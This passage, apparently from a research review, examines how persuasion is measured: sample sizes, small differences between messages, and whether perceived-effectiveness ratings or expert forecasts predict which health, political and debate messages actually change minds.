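Here d is the true difference between the two effects, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how widely they spread. A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The additional 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. If the true difference is 2 points on a 100-point scale and σ is 25, then

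n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450

Using each person's earlier answer reduces the number of people needed, because it accounts for part of the spread in later answers. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply n, the number needed without the earlier answers, by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, and the experiment needs about 880 people per message.

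| True difference between messages | People per message, asked only afterwards | People per message, with an earlier answer (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 392 | 141 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 882 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,528 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 14,112 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, because d is squared. This also gives a way to judge the bias that Jordan and colleagues found. If asking beforehand shrank a two-point difference by a quarter, to 1.5 points, the experiment would need about 1,570 people per message, still well below 2,450. With a correlation of 0.8, asking beforehand would increase the number of people needed only if it shrank the difference by more than 40%.

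Comparing many messages is harder still. Twenty messages make 190 possible pairs, and if all twenty were equally persuasive, about nine or ten pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can use a stricter threshold, but they then need more participants to detect real differences.

### How much messages differ

The differences that researchers want to detect are usually small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) combined 30 earlier reviews covering 1,149 studies. Each review concerned one choice a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to answer the other side's objections. The median effect was a correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On the flats scale, with a standard deviation of 25, that is a difference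 of about 5 points.

An experiment needs about 780 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The median study had 161, which gives it about a one in four chance. With so few people, the measured difference would have to be at least 7.7 points to be significant, so any study that detected a true 5-point difference would exaggerate it by more than half. O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that the reviews' averages will also be too high if journals favour significant results.

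The choice that worked better on average often did worse in a particular study. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. For stories, the average correlation was 0.067 in their favour, but the interval ran from −0.107 to 0.237. The interval included both positive and negative values in 28 of the 30 reviews. One exception was using more evidence, which helped across the whole interval. Accounting for the audience or topic did little to make the results more consistent.

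None of this means that persuasive messages don't work. If two messages each raise support by 20 points, the difference between them is zero.

Campaign advertisements differ by even less. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones, with about 500,000 participants. Campaigns had paid the company Swayable to test the ads during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Participants watched an ad or an unrelated public service video, then rated their likelihood of voting for the candidates, which the researchers converted to a 100-point scale. The researchers had every eligible experiment from Swayable, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results.

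| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of the ads' true effects | Average number of people per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 479 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 348 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 717 |

If the true effects follow a bell curve, the effects of two presidential ads picked at random would differ by about 0.4 points on average. Under the same assumptions as in the flats example, detecting that difference would take about 22,000 people per ad, even if people's earlier answers correlated strongly with their later ones.

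The researchers could estimate how much the ads' true effects vary without knowing each ad's effect precisely. Suppose chance alone would give a set of estimates a standard deviation of 1.0, and the actual estimates have a standard deviation of 1.1. Variances add, so the true effects have a standard deviation of √(1.1² − 1.0²), or about 0.46. Real differences between the ads then account for only 17% of the variance in the estimates, so the ad with the highest estimate may rank first mostly by chance. Even a persuasiveness label that matched the true effects perfectly would correlate with these estimates at only about 0.42.

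Small differences can still matter to a campaign. An ad one standard deviation above average was roughly 50% more effective than the average ad. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign with a $5 million media budget gained about 15,000 extra votes by testing several ads and running the best one. The vote estimate assumes that an ad's relative advantage in a survey carries over to real broadcasts.

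Campaigns would save money if they could recognise the more effective ads by looking at them. Research assistants coded the ads' features, such as tone, emotion, speaker and use of facts, but no feature predicted larger effects across all three sets of elections. In both sets of 2020 elections, ads that the assistants considered "pushy" improved opinions of the candidates more, but this didn't hold for voting intentions.

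### What survey experiments miss

Participants in an experiment have the text in front of them and usually a reason to finish the survey, but someone who came across the reply about the flats on a phone might read one line and scroll on. If the reply raises support by two points among people who read it, but only one in ten of those who see it do, the average effect among everyone who sees it is 0.2 points. A less persuasive reply with a more inviting first sentence could therefore raise support for the flats more. Researchers could allow for this by letting participants choose what to read and counting everyone they offered the text to.

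Participants may also guess what the study is testing and give the answer they think the researchers want. The guess is easy for someone who reads an argument for the flats and then rates the flats. The control group won't remove this problem, because people who read about sleep have fewer clues. Comparing two arguments for the flats reduces the problem, since both groups can make the same guess.

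Participants who drop out can also bias the result. If opponents of the flats find the reply irritating and quit, the remaining readers will look more supportive even if nobody has changed their mind. Swayable kept incomplete records of who left, but 22 of its studies from 2020 had fuller ones. In those studies, about 4% of participants dropped out after their video began, and the choice of video significantly affected who finished in only one study. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so dropouts probably caused little bias in those studies.

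Most of these experiments measure opinions within minutes of the message. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock followed participants in 18 experiments and found that about half of the average effect remained after ten days. New information had a longer-lasting effect than framing, which draws attention to a particular side of an issue. Researchers who measure opinions only immediately can therefore choose the less effective message in the long run. If one argument raises support by four points but keeps a quarter of its effect, and another raises it by three points and keeps three-quarters, the first ends up with a one-point effect and the second with 2.25 points.

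A higher rating for the flats also doesn't show that anyone will sign a petition or vote for a councillor who backs them. Hewitt and colleagues cite a review by O'Keefe suggesting that messages that do better on survey measures also tend to change behaviour more. This gives some support for using surveys to rank messages, though it doesn't show how much behaviour will change. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effects of different campaign ads shrink by the same proportion outside surveys, because that would require field experiments on many ads. A 2018 review of field experiments found only one published study of candidates' television ads, and it was too small to compare one ad with another.

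## Whether ratings identify the messages that change minds

A charity with thirty anti-smoking scripts can't afford to film and test them all. It might show the scripts to a few hundred smokers, ask how convincing each one is, and film those with the highest ratings. This helps only if the higher-rated scripts also change more minds, and two reviews of the evidence seem to disagree about whether they do.

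In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it advocated. They had adjusted this figure upwards to allow for unreliable measurement. They concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns, an assumption other researchers had tended to make without testing it.

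In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons of two messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58% of them, which he couldn't distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on the two measures was −0.053.

### Correlations across people and across messages

Both results can be right, because Dillard and colleagues compared people and O'Keefe compared messages. The 0.41 is an individual-level correlation, meaning that people who rated a message highly also tended to hold the attitude it advocated. The −0.053 is a message-level correlation, calculated from each message's average rating and average effect, and this is the kind a charity needs when choosing between scripts.

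O'Keefe invented a small dataset to show how much a message's ratings can differ from its effect on attitudes. In it, twelve people each see one of three messages, rate it, and then have their attitude measured.

| Message | Each person's rating and attitude | Average rating | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 and 48, 62 and 58, 72 and 68, 82 and 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50 and 50, 60 and 60, 70 and 70, 80 and 80 | 65 | 65 |
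| C | 48 and 52, 58 and 62, 68 and 72, 78 and 82 | 63 | 67 |

The correlation between ratings and attitudes is 0.96 across the twelve people but −1.00 across the three messages. Message A has the highest average rating and the lowest average attitude, so a campaign that relied on ratings would choose the worst of the three.

The arithmetic shows why. To calculate the individual-level correlation, multiply each person's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average attitude, and add up the results. Differences between people who saw the same message contribute 1,500 to this sum, and differences between the messages contribute −32. Dividing by the total variation, which here is 1,532 for both ratings and attitudes, gives

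r = (1,500 − 32) / (1,500 + 32) = 0.96

If the ratings had ordered the messages correctly by the same margins, the −32 would become +32 and the correlation would be 1.00. The individual-level correlation is therefore almost the same whether the ratings order the messages perfectly or exactly backwards.

In real data, differences between messages can account for an even smaller share of the variation in support. If people's support for the flats has a standard deviation of 25 points, and the average effects of different arguments have a standard deviation of 1 point, the arguments account for about 0.16% of that variation. An individual-level correlation would then reflect nearly only differences between people.

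Even O'Keefe made this mistake. His 2018 review treated individual-level correlations as evidence about messages, and he later quoted the passage as a particularly clear example of the error. In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, he calls it the atomistic fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about groups from correlations among their members. The fallacy also applies outside persuasion. He imagines a factory where denser widgets are generally better, but the machine that makes the densest widgets on average also makes the worst ones.

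The two kinds of correlation have also differed in real research. One review that O'Keefe discusses found a correlation of 0.54 between how guilty people felt and their health attitudes and intentions, and concluded that guilt appeals are a powerful tool. But an experiment that compared messages arousing more and less guilt found no difference in attitudes or intentions. In another project, people who felt more shame had stronger intentions to give to charity, but appeals that aroused more shame did not strengthen those intentions.

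The individual-level evidence might be stronger if finding a message effective caused people to be persuaded. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard, Shen and Vail modelled two datasets on fear appeals, with 202 and 204 participants, and found more support for the judgement leading to persuasion than for the reverse. However, their data were cross-sectional, so they can't settle the direction of cause and effect. Even if the judgement does contribute to persuasion, a message can also work in other ways. Smokers might find a polished advertisement more convincing than a plain one, but the plain one might lead more of them to quit because it gives a helpline number.

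### How much O'Keefe's figures rule out

O'Keefe's results are a reason not to rely on ratings, but they don't show that ratings are worthless. If the 151 comparisons were independent, the 58% result would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The range would be wider if some comparisons share a message or a study, because those comparisons aren't independent.

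The average correlation is also uncertain. When a study compares only two messages, the rank correlation must be either 1 or −1, so results from such studies vary widely. If all 35 studies had been like this, the average would have a standard error of about 0.17, and the data would be compatible with a true average between about −0.39 and 0.28. Studies with more messages would narrow that range.

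His two figures are also slightly inconsistent. If ratings and effects follow bell curves, identifying the better message in 58% of pairs corresponds to a message-level correlation of about 0.25, well above −0.053. The difference may arise because a study with many messages contributes many pairs but only one correlation.

A method that picked the better of two scripts 58% of the time would be only slightly better than a coin toss. If the scripts differ by 2 points in their effect on support, using the method would gain an average of 0.16 points over choosing at random.

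### Ratings and readiness to change

O'Keefe proposes that ratings may reflect the raters more than the messages. For example, someone who has already set a date to quit smoking might think an anti-smoking advertisement makes good points, while a committed smoker thinks it is stupid. If six months later the first person has quit and the second hasn't, the ratings predicted who would quit, even if the advertisement influenced neither of them.

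Suppose 100 smokers watch an advertisement that has no effect. The 50 who were already planning to quit rate it 4 out of 5, and 20 of them later try to quit. The other 50 rate it 2, and 5 of them try. The correlation between ratings and quit attempts is about 0.35. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer found smaller correlations when they reviewed six studies that followed people over time after they had rated anti-tobacco messages: 0.20 with quitting behaviour and 0.26 with intentions to quit. Smokers' existing readiness to quit could therefore account for correlations of that size on its own, even though the ratings came first.

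Much evidence shows that ratings vary with what people already think and do. Daily smokers considered pictorial warnings less effective than occasional smokers did. People who had taken an HIV test in the past year gave higher ratings to messages encouraging testing. The more often people drank, the more effective they rated beer advertisements. In two studies that measured how close people were to changing their behaviour, those who were closer generally gave messages better ratings.

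These findings fit O'Keefe's proposal but don't prove it, because someone who is ready to quit may also be easier for an advertisement to influence. To separate the effect of readiness from that of the advertisement, researchers could measure readiness beforehand and randomly assign some people to see no advertisement. If people who rated the advertisement highly quit more often than equally ready people who didn't see it, the advertisement probably helped them.

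Readiness can also explain why the individual-level correlation could be positive while the message-level one is close to zero. If researchers assign messages at random, readiness raises some ratings and lowers others within every group, but its effects largely cancel out when the researchers compare the groups' averages.

O'Keefe suggests that campaigns could use ratings to find people who are likely to change, and design different messages for those who aren't. That would be a sensible use of the individual-level correlation, because the task is to predict which people are likely to change.

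### What the defenders of ratings would need to show

The *Journal of Communication* published three replies to O'Keefe's review. In one, Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed to the variety of measures and study designs and called for more research. Some researchers had asked whether a message was believable or easy to understand, others had asked whether it made people want to change, and many had combined the two kinds of question.

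Baig (2021), working with Noar and others, distinguishes message perceptions from effects perceptions. Message perceptions are judgements of the text or advertisement, such as whether it grabs attention or is convincing. Effects perceptions are judgements of its influence on the person answering ("This ad makes me want to quit smoking"). In Baig's study of anti-smoking messages, effects perceptions were associated with quitting behaviours, and message perceptions with attention. Similarly, in an earlier study of anti-smoking advertisements, only the more personal ratings predicted behaviour three weeks later. But smokers who gave higher message-perception ratings to advertisements from the American campaign *Tips From Former Smokers* were more likely to try to quit.

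If the choice of question explains O'Keefe's results, effects perceptions should have a clearly higher message-level correlation than message perceptions. Most of the evidence that effects perceptions are better is individual-level, and readiness to quit could also explain it. A smoker who already wants to quit can easily agree that an advertisement "makes me want to quit", which would be another case of the response substitution that Graham and Coppock found. The question that best predicts who will quit may therefore be the one most biased by existing plans.

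Another possible defence of ratings is that the studies had too few raters. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the whole target audience would rate one script 0.2 points above another on average. The script the audience prefers would get the higher average rating about 74% of the time with 30 raters per script, and about 95% of the time with 200. More raters can help find the script the audience likes best, but they can't make liking a better guide to persuasion. To support this defence, researchers would need to show that ratings from larger samples match measured effects more often.

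The measured effects are also noisy. Suppose two scripts really differ by 2 points on a 100-point scale, answers have a standard deviation of 25, and 100 people see each script. The better script would then win the experiment only about 71% of the time, so even perfect ratings would appear wrong in about 29% of comparisons. Under these assumptions, ratings that identified the better script 69% of the time would match the experimental winner about 58% of the time, the figure O'Keefe found.

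This objection is serious because, as O'Keefe and Hoeken found, true differences between messages are usually small. Researchers could test it by checking whether ratings do better in large experiments, or on pairs of messages whose effects differ substantially. But if ratings work only when the differences are large, they won't help with most of the choices that campaigns face, although choosing the less effective message matters little when the differences are tiny.

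Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argue that the success of real campaigns strengthens the case for using ratings to plan them. However, a campaign's success doesn't show that the ratings helped. If all thirty of the charity's scripts would have persuaded some smokers to quit, the charity could have picked one at random and still run a successful campaign. To show that ratings helped, Davis and Duke would need a comparison with the scripts that campaigns rejected, or with campaigns that chose their scripts some other way.

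Cappella replied that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. The most useful evidence for this comes from *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements* (2013), by Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz, in which 1,139 smokers each watched four anti-smoking advertisements chosen at random from a set of 100. The advertisements' average ratings across the sample predicted smokers' intentions to quit. The researchers used these averages instead of each smoker's own ratings, so a smoker who was about to quit could do little to inflate the scores of the advertisements they saw.

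O'Keefe correctly objects that nobody can tell how effective any one advertisement was, because each person saw four before stating an intention. Random selection still makes the evidence more informative than his objection suggests, because smokers who happened to get four highly rated advertisements should otherwise resemble those who got four poorly rated ones. If they ended up with stronger intentions to quit, the higher-rated advertisements were probably more persuasive on average. The result concerns only intentions, on one topic, and about 46 viewers per advertisement are too few to choose reliably between two particular advertisements.

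Researchers have sometimes had the right data and not used it. One team randomly assigned smokers to one of two messages and measured their later behaviour, but combined the two groups and reported only individual-level results.

### The vaping trial

Ma, Noar and colleagues compared effects perceptions and message perceptions in a trial of 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who were open to vaping. They randomly assigned the participants to watch one of three sets of videos. Two sets came from *The Real Cost*, a government campaign against youth tobacco use, with one about the health harms of vaping and the other about addiction. The control videos showed black text on a white screen, read aloud, with neutral information about subjects such as how manufacturers make vaping devices.

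The participants watched the same three videos in each of three weekly sessions and completed a final survey a week later. They answered three questions about a video's effects on them, such as how much it discouraged them from vaping, and six about the video itself, such as whether it was convincing. The outcome was susceptibility to vaping, measured on a scale from 1 to 4 as the average of their answers to three questions about whether they might vape in future.

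| | Campaign videos | Control videos |
|---|---|---|
| Effects perceptions (1 to 5), first session | 3.89 | 2.91 |
| Message perceptions (1 to 5), first session | 4.28 | 4.03 |
| Susceptibility to vaping (1 to 4), final survey | 2.18 | 2.36 |

The campaign videos scored higher than the control videos on both kinds of rating and left participants less open to vaping, so the ratings agreed with the outcome. But this was an easy test, because few campaign planners would need ratings to choose between a professional advertisement and neutral text on a white screen. Participants still gave the control videos 4.03 out of 5 on questions about whether they were convincing, powerful and worth remembering, which suggests that young people can give a high score to a video that isn't trying to persuade them.

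The comparison of the two sets of campaign videos was closer to a real planning decision. The health videos got higher ratings than the addiction videos on both kinds of question. Average susceptibility was also lower in the health group (2.16 compared with 2.21), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial that measured susceptibility only once would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and this trial had about 500. The ratings may have identified the better set, but the trial can't confirm it.

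Most of the trial's other evidence compares individuals. Participants who gave higher effects-perception scores in the first session were less susceptible to vaping throughout the trial, with a standardised coefficient of −0.38, compared with −0.17 for message perceptions. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and several other characteristics, but not for how susceptible each participant was before watching the videos. A teenager who had almost decided against vaping could rate the videos as discouraging and later score low on susceptibility, even if the videos had no influence.

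Ma and colleagues also estimated how much of the campaign's effect "went through" the ratings. By their calculation, effects perceptions accounted for all of it and message perceptions for 17%. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

Effect through ratings = (effect of the videos on ratings) × (association between ratings and susceptibility)

Random assignment makes the first number trustworthy. But nobody assigned the ratings at random, so the second number reflects readiness as well as any influence of the videos. If readiness inflates the second number, it also inflates the share attributed to the ratings. Ma and colleagues say they don't know whether effects perceptions are a step toward persuasion or only a sign of it.

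They also acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate individual messages, because everyone watched three videos and answered the outcome questions about vaping in general. The trial is good evidence that the campaign reduced susceptibility, and that questions about effects distinguish a real campaign from a neutral video better than questions about the message do. It provides little evidence about the correlation between individual messages' ratings and their effects, because it compares only three sets of videos, one of which was not meant to persuade.

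### Highly rated messages about COVID-19

In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) followed the procedure a campaign would use. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they gathered 56 messages asking people to stay at home. They based 31 on persuasion research and chose the other 25 from 600 written by members of the public. In two rounds, 1,596 people each rated ten messages from 1 to 9 on questions such as how convincing they found the reason given.

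The researchers compared the ratings with those of a standard message, which described how the virus spreads and asked people to stay at home and avoid contact with others when they went out. They then tested four of the five highest-rated messages in experiments. They dropped the fifth, about how quickly the virus spreads, because it had done no better than the standard message in the second round of ratings. Each participant read one message and reported how often they intended to take precautions. The researchers compared these intentions with what participants had been doing before.

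The table compares each message with the standard one. Ratings are in points on the nine-point scale. The May experiment combined six behaviours into an overall score, and the later experiments used a scale from 0 to 100, so the columns aren't comparable.

| What the message emphasised | Rating | May 2020 | June–July 2020 | Mid-July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying health workers' sacrifices | +0.54 | +0.01 | +2.47 | −0.77 |
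| Limited hospital capacity | +0.46 | +0.07 | +1.76 | Not tested |
| A 26-year-old on a ventilator | +0.32 | +0.08 | +0.52 | Not tested |
| Protecting vulnerable people | +0.29 | +0.03 | +1.11 | Not tested |

Only one of the nine experimental differences was statistically significant. The message about health workers, which had the highest rating, beat the standard message by 2.47 points out of 100 in the second experiment. Pink and colleagues repeated that comparison two weeks later with 568 people and found no advantage. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an advantage of about half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

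In the May experiment, the standard message and three of the four highly rated ones significantly increased people's intentions to take precautions compared with reading nothing, and the fourth had a nearly significant effect. The reminder to take precautions therefore seems to have mattered more than the persuasive technique.

These results don't show that the ratings were wrong. Eight of the nine differences favoured the higher-rated message, although the differences within an experiment share a control group, so one unusually low average for the standard message could have made all four alternatives look better. The rank correlation between the four messages' ratings and their effects was also unstable, at −0.4 in May and 0.8 in the second experiment, which is unsurprising with only four messages.

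A shortage of raters is unlikely to explain the disappointing results, because each message had roughly 180 ratings or more in each round it entered. The type of question might explain them, since the raters judged how convincing the reasons were, not what effect they would have. A message can also lose its effect between the rating and the campaign for reasons that raters could not have known about. The ratings began in March 2020, but by late May many states were relaxing their stay-at-home orders, and some participants doubted that hospitals were still under strain. For the later experiments, the researchers rewrote the messages to recommend masks, distancing and handwashing.

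Pink and colleagues tested only messages from the top of the ranking, so their experiments don't show whether ratings can identify ineffective messages. Raters gave low scores to messages that compared the pandemic to a war or appealed to patriotism, and scored warnings about police citations below the standard message. Those messages might have failed in an experiment or done as well as the top-rated ones. Researchers could find out by testing a few messages from the bottom of the ranking alongside those from the top.

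A campaign could run a randomised experiment that measures attitudes or intentions instead of asking for ratings. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes and intentions were very similar to their relative effects on behaviour.

### From health campaigns to debate text

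The mathematical point also applies to debate text, so the correlation Greschner and colleagues found between trust and convincingness can't show which arguments will change the most minds. The mathematics doesn't settle whether labels and outcomes actually diverge for debate text, and health campaigns are an imperfect guide to whether they do.

Most people who see an anti-smoking advertisement already know that smoking is harmful, and many smokers want to quit, so the advertisement has to get them to act on that wish. A reply about the flats has to change an opinion, and its readers may disagree about whether the goal is desirable. The side a reader already takes may therefore influence ratings of debate text even more than ratings of advertisements. Durmus and Cardie's results from debate.org suggest this, since voters' beliefs predicted whom they would award points to much better than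 the debaters' language did.

Debate annotators, by contrast, usually judge texts for somebody else. IBM's crowdworkers said whether they would recommend an argument to a friend, whatever their own opinion. If researchers average those answers and compare them with opinion change in different people, an easily persuaded reader can't raise both the rating and the measured change. In this respect, debate labels resemble the averaged ratings that Bigsby and colleagues used, which are some of the better evidence for ratings. But annotators who try to ignore their own opinions can't report how a text affects them, so debate labels would lose the apparent advantage that questions about personal effects have in health research.

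Debate texts also vary more in quality than advertisements do. Professionals have usually written the advertisements a health agency tests, and someone has already removed the obvious failures. A forum thread can contain a careful argument, a joke and an insult. If the true effects of debate texts also vary more, ratings could rank them more accurately. Guo and colleagues' forum ratings are consistent with this. They put a comment with a delta above one without in about 77% of random pairings, well above 58%, though the 77% may overstate the ratings' accuracy.

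Labels may therefore be better at separating a serious argument from an insult than at choosing between two serious arguments. To test this, researchers would need annotators to label a wide range of replies. They would then randomly assign the same replies to other readers and measure those readers' opinions. If the true message-level correlation were 0.25, they would need about 120 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if they could measure every reply's effect perfectly.

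## Whether experts and laypeople can predict what changes others' minds

An annotator who picks the more persuasive of two arguments is often predicting how strangers will respond, as Persing and Ng's annotators did for uncommitted readers. Unlike a rating of one's own reaction, such a prediction can be wrong. Researchers can test how accurate people's predictions are by collecting them for a set of messages and comparing them with the messages' measured effects in an experiment.

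A forecaster can be close on the size of the effects and still get their order wrong. Suppose an experiment finds that an argument about rents raises support for new flats by two points and an argument about local shops raises it by one. A forecaster who predicted one point for rents and two for shops would be off by only one point on each, but would have picked the wrong argument as the more persuasive.

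| | Rents | Local shops | Picked the better argument? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 2 | 1 | | |
| Shopkeeper's forecast | 12 | 9 | Yes | 82 |
| Consultant's forecast | 1 | 2 | No | 1 |

The squared error is the square of the gap between forecast and effect, so large misses count heavily. The consultant knows that arguments rarely have much effect and so scores far better on this measure, but would tell the campaign to use the weaker argument. Persuasiveness labels are mostly used to rank texts, so for them picking the better argument matters more than a low squared error.

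### Campaign professionals and the public

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of how persuasive 172 real messages on 21 American political issues would be. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* gives two examples about cannabis. The Heritage Foundation warned that legalisation would increase demand and drug-related crime, and the Marijuana Policy Project argued that the government could spend the money on testing rape kits instead of arresting people for possession.

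To measure the effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions and collected 67,215 answers. The 1,524 professionals who made forecasts worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). They made 22,763 forecasts, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442.

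Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how much messages would move people, and once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the professionals' forecasts were not meaningfully better than the public's. Highly experienced professionals and self-described experts on an issue did no better, although 65% of the professionals had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped develop messages.

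The task differs somewhat from a consultant's normal work. A consultant who knows one district well may be better at choosing messages for that district than for a national sample. Also, 72% of the professionals were Democrats, so the results are weaker evidence about Republican consultants.

*What Persuades Voters?*, by the company Swayable, found a similar failure with advertisements. Yale students trained by political scientists predicted the effectiveness of 1,120 advertisements and other items from the 2020 campaign. The correlation between their predictions and the measured effects was 0.0 in three categories and 0.1 in the fourth. Swayable sells message testing, so it benefits if people believe that intuition fails, and its slides overstate the students' expertise by calling them "experts".

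### Messages about masks

Experts did better in a study of public health messages. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. The messages gave reasons such as protecting the community, patriotic duty and reviving the economy. An experiment with 4,931 Republicans and Democrats had already compared the seven messages with a baseline message. It measured attitudes, intentions, whether people signed a pledge to wear a mask, and whether they copied a link to share it.

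Each person forecast the effect of every message on every outcome for each party, making 56 forecasts on a scale from −1 to 1 standard deviations. Academics' average squared error was 0.29 lower than laypeople's, and practitioners' was 0.25 lower. These gaps are large, since forecasting the maximum effect for a message that has no effect gives a squared error of 1.

But all three groups were too optimistic. The experiment found no good evidence that any of the messages worked better than the baseline, so a forecast of zero for all 56 effects would have scored very well. Much of the experts' advantage may therefore have come from expecting less, like the consultant's in the example, and it doesn't show that they could pick the best message. When the researchers averaged everyone's forecasts, the correlation with the 56 measured effects was −0.03. In a separate analysis of individual forecasts,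 the relationship was positive but tiny. A forecast one standard deviation higher went with a measured effect only 0.03 standard deviations higher.

The same people were much better at predicting how Republicans and Democrats would answer after the baseline message alone, with a correlation of 0.82 across those eight forecasts. They had a fair idea of where each party stood on masks, even though they could barely predict which message would change that.

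### Articles for climate sceptics

Forecasters can also underestimate how much a text will affect its readers. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked 795 people to predict how each of 60 news articles about climate change would affect sceptics, moderates and advocates of climate action. The forecasters came from all three groups. The table gives their average forecasts in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more concern about the climate or more support for action.

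| Forecasters | Sceptical readers | Moderate readers | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | −0.52 | +0.35 | +1.26 |
| Moderates | −0.09 | +0.71 | +1.17 |
| Advocates | −0.04 | +0.94 | +1.42 |

The researchers then recruited 1,000 sceptics and randomly assigned two-thirds of them to read one of the articles and the rest to read something unrelated. The articles raised an overall index of climate attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations. Beliefs about climate change rose by 0.23, while support for policies, intended actions and donations didn't change detectably. The forecasts and the measured effects use different standard deviations, so only their directions are comparable.

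Sceptics wrongly predicted that the articles would backfire with other sceptics, though Tohidi and colleagues had expected them to be the best judges of their own group. Advocates predicted almost no change, which was also wrong for beliefs but reasonable for policies and behaviour. These results count against trying to fix persuasiveness labels by recruiting annotators from the target audience, at least on a subject this divisive.

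Forecasters didn't identify the more effective articles either. Sceptics and advocates both predicted that 35 of the articles would backfire, and advocates predicted that another 21 would persuade sceptics. The two sets had similar effects. However, the researchers had chosen all 60 articles because an earlier group of raters thought them the most persuasive, so forecasters never had to distinguish promising articles from very weak ones.

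### Guessing debate votes and deltas

Few studies have asked people to guess outcomes from online debates. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) showed crowdworkers political debates from debate.org, each with a description of someone who had voted on it, including details such as education, gender and party. The crowdworkers guessed both the voter's position on the proposition before the debate (agree, disagree or undecided) and their position after it.

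Crowdworkers correctly guessed the voter's position before the debate 39.3% of the time and the position afterwards 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But guessing the later position correctly doesn't necessarily mean predicting persuasion, because many voters kept the position they started with. One crowdworker reasoned that a voter who was a Democrat, white and female would probably support gay rights, a guess that didn't depend on what the debaters wrote.

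Rescala and colleagues also found that a single voter agreed with the majority 60.7% of the time about which debater had made the more convincing arguments, again with three options. This compares voters' judgements with each other, so it measures how well they would guess each other's verdicts by giving their own, not whether they could tell who had changed more minds.

Tests of whether people can guess which replies earned deltas seem even rarer. Guo and colleagues' reservists rated persuasiveness, and Tan and colleagues' pilot tested whether people could tell which posters were open to change, rather than which replies would change their views. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks language models almost exactly the right question, whether a reply changed the poster's view. Researchers could give people the same posts and replies but would have to hide the poster's answer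 and the votes.

### Why people get it wrong

The presidential advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied typically differed by a few tenths of a point in their average effect, which is too small a difference to detect from any single viewer's reaction.

People also rarely find out whether they were right. A consultant whose candidate wins can't tell whether the advertisement helped, because nobody knows how the same election would have gone without it. According to Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, only 53% of the professionals in Broockman and colleagues' survey said they often used rigorous testing. Poor feedback would explain why long experience didn't help, but it may not be the whole explanation. Broockman and colleagues found that differences in professionals' information environments did little to explain their accuracy. Lessons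 from one campaign may also go out of date, as they did between 2018 and 2020 in Hewitt and colleagues' data.

Lack of effort could contribute too. Dimant and colleagues offered 1,034 people a weak incentive, a draw for ten $50 gift cards in which more accurate forecasts earned more tickets. But they cite an earlier forecasting study in which payment made no significant difference to accuracy.

Forecasters may also project their own reactions onto others. In the climate study, advocates expected nearly three times as much change in moderate readers as sceptics expected from the same articles. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, progressive campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. Age could matter a good deal, since in Swayable's data the correlation between an advertisement's effect on 18- to 24-year-olds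 and its effect on people aged 55 and over was only 0.13. The evidence for projection is mixed, however, because the mask forecasters' own party made little difference to their forecasts.

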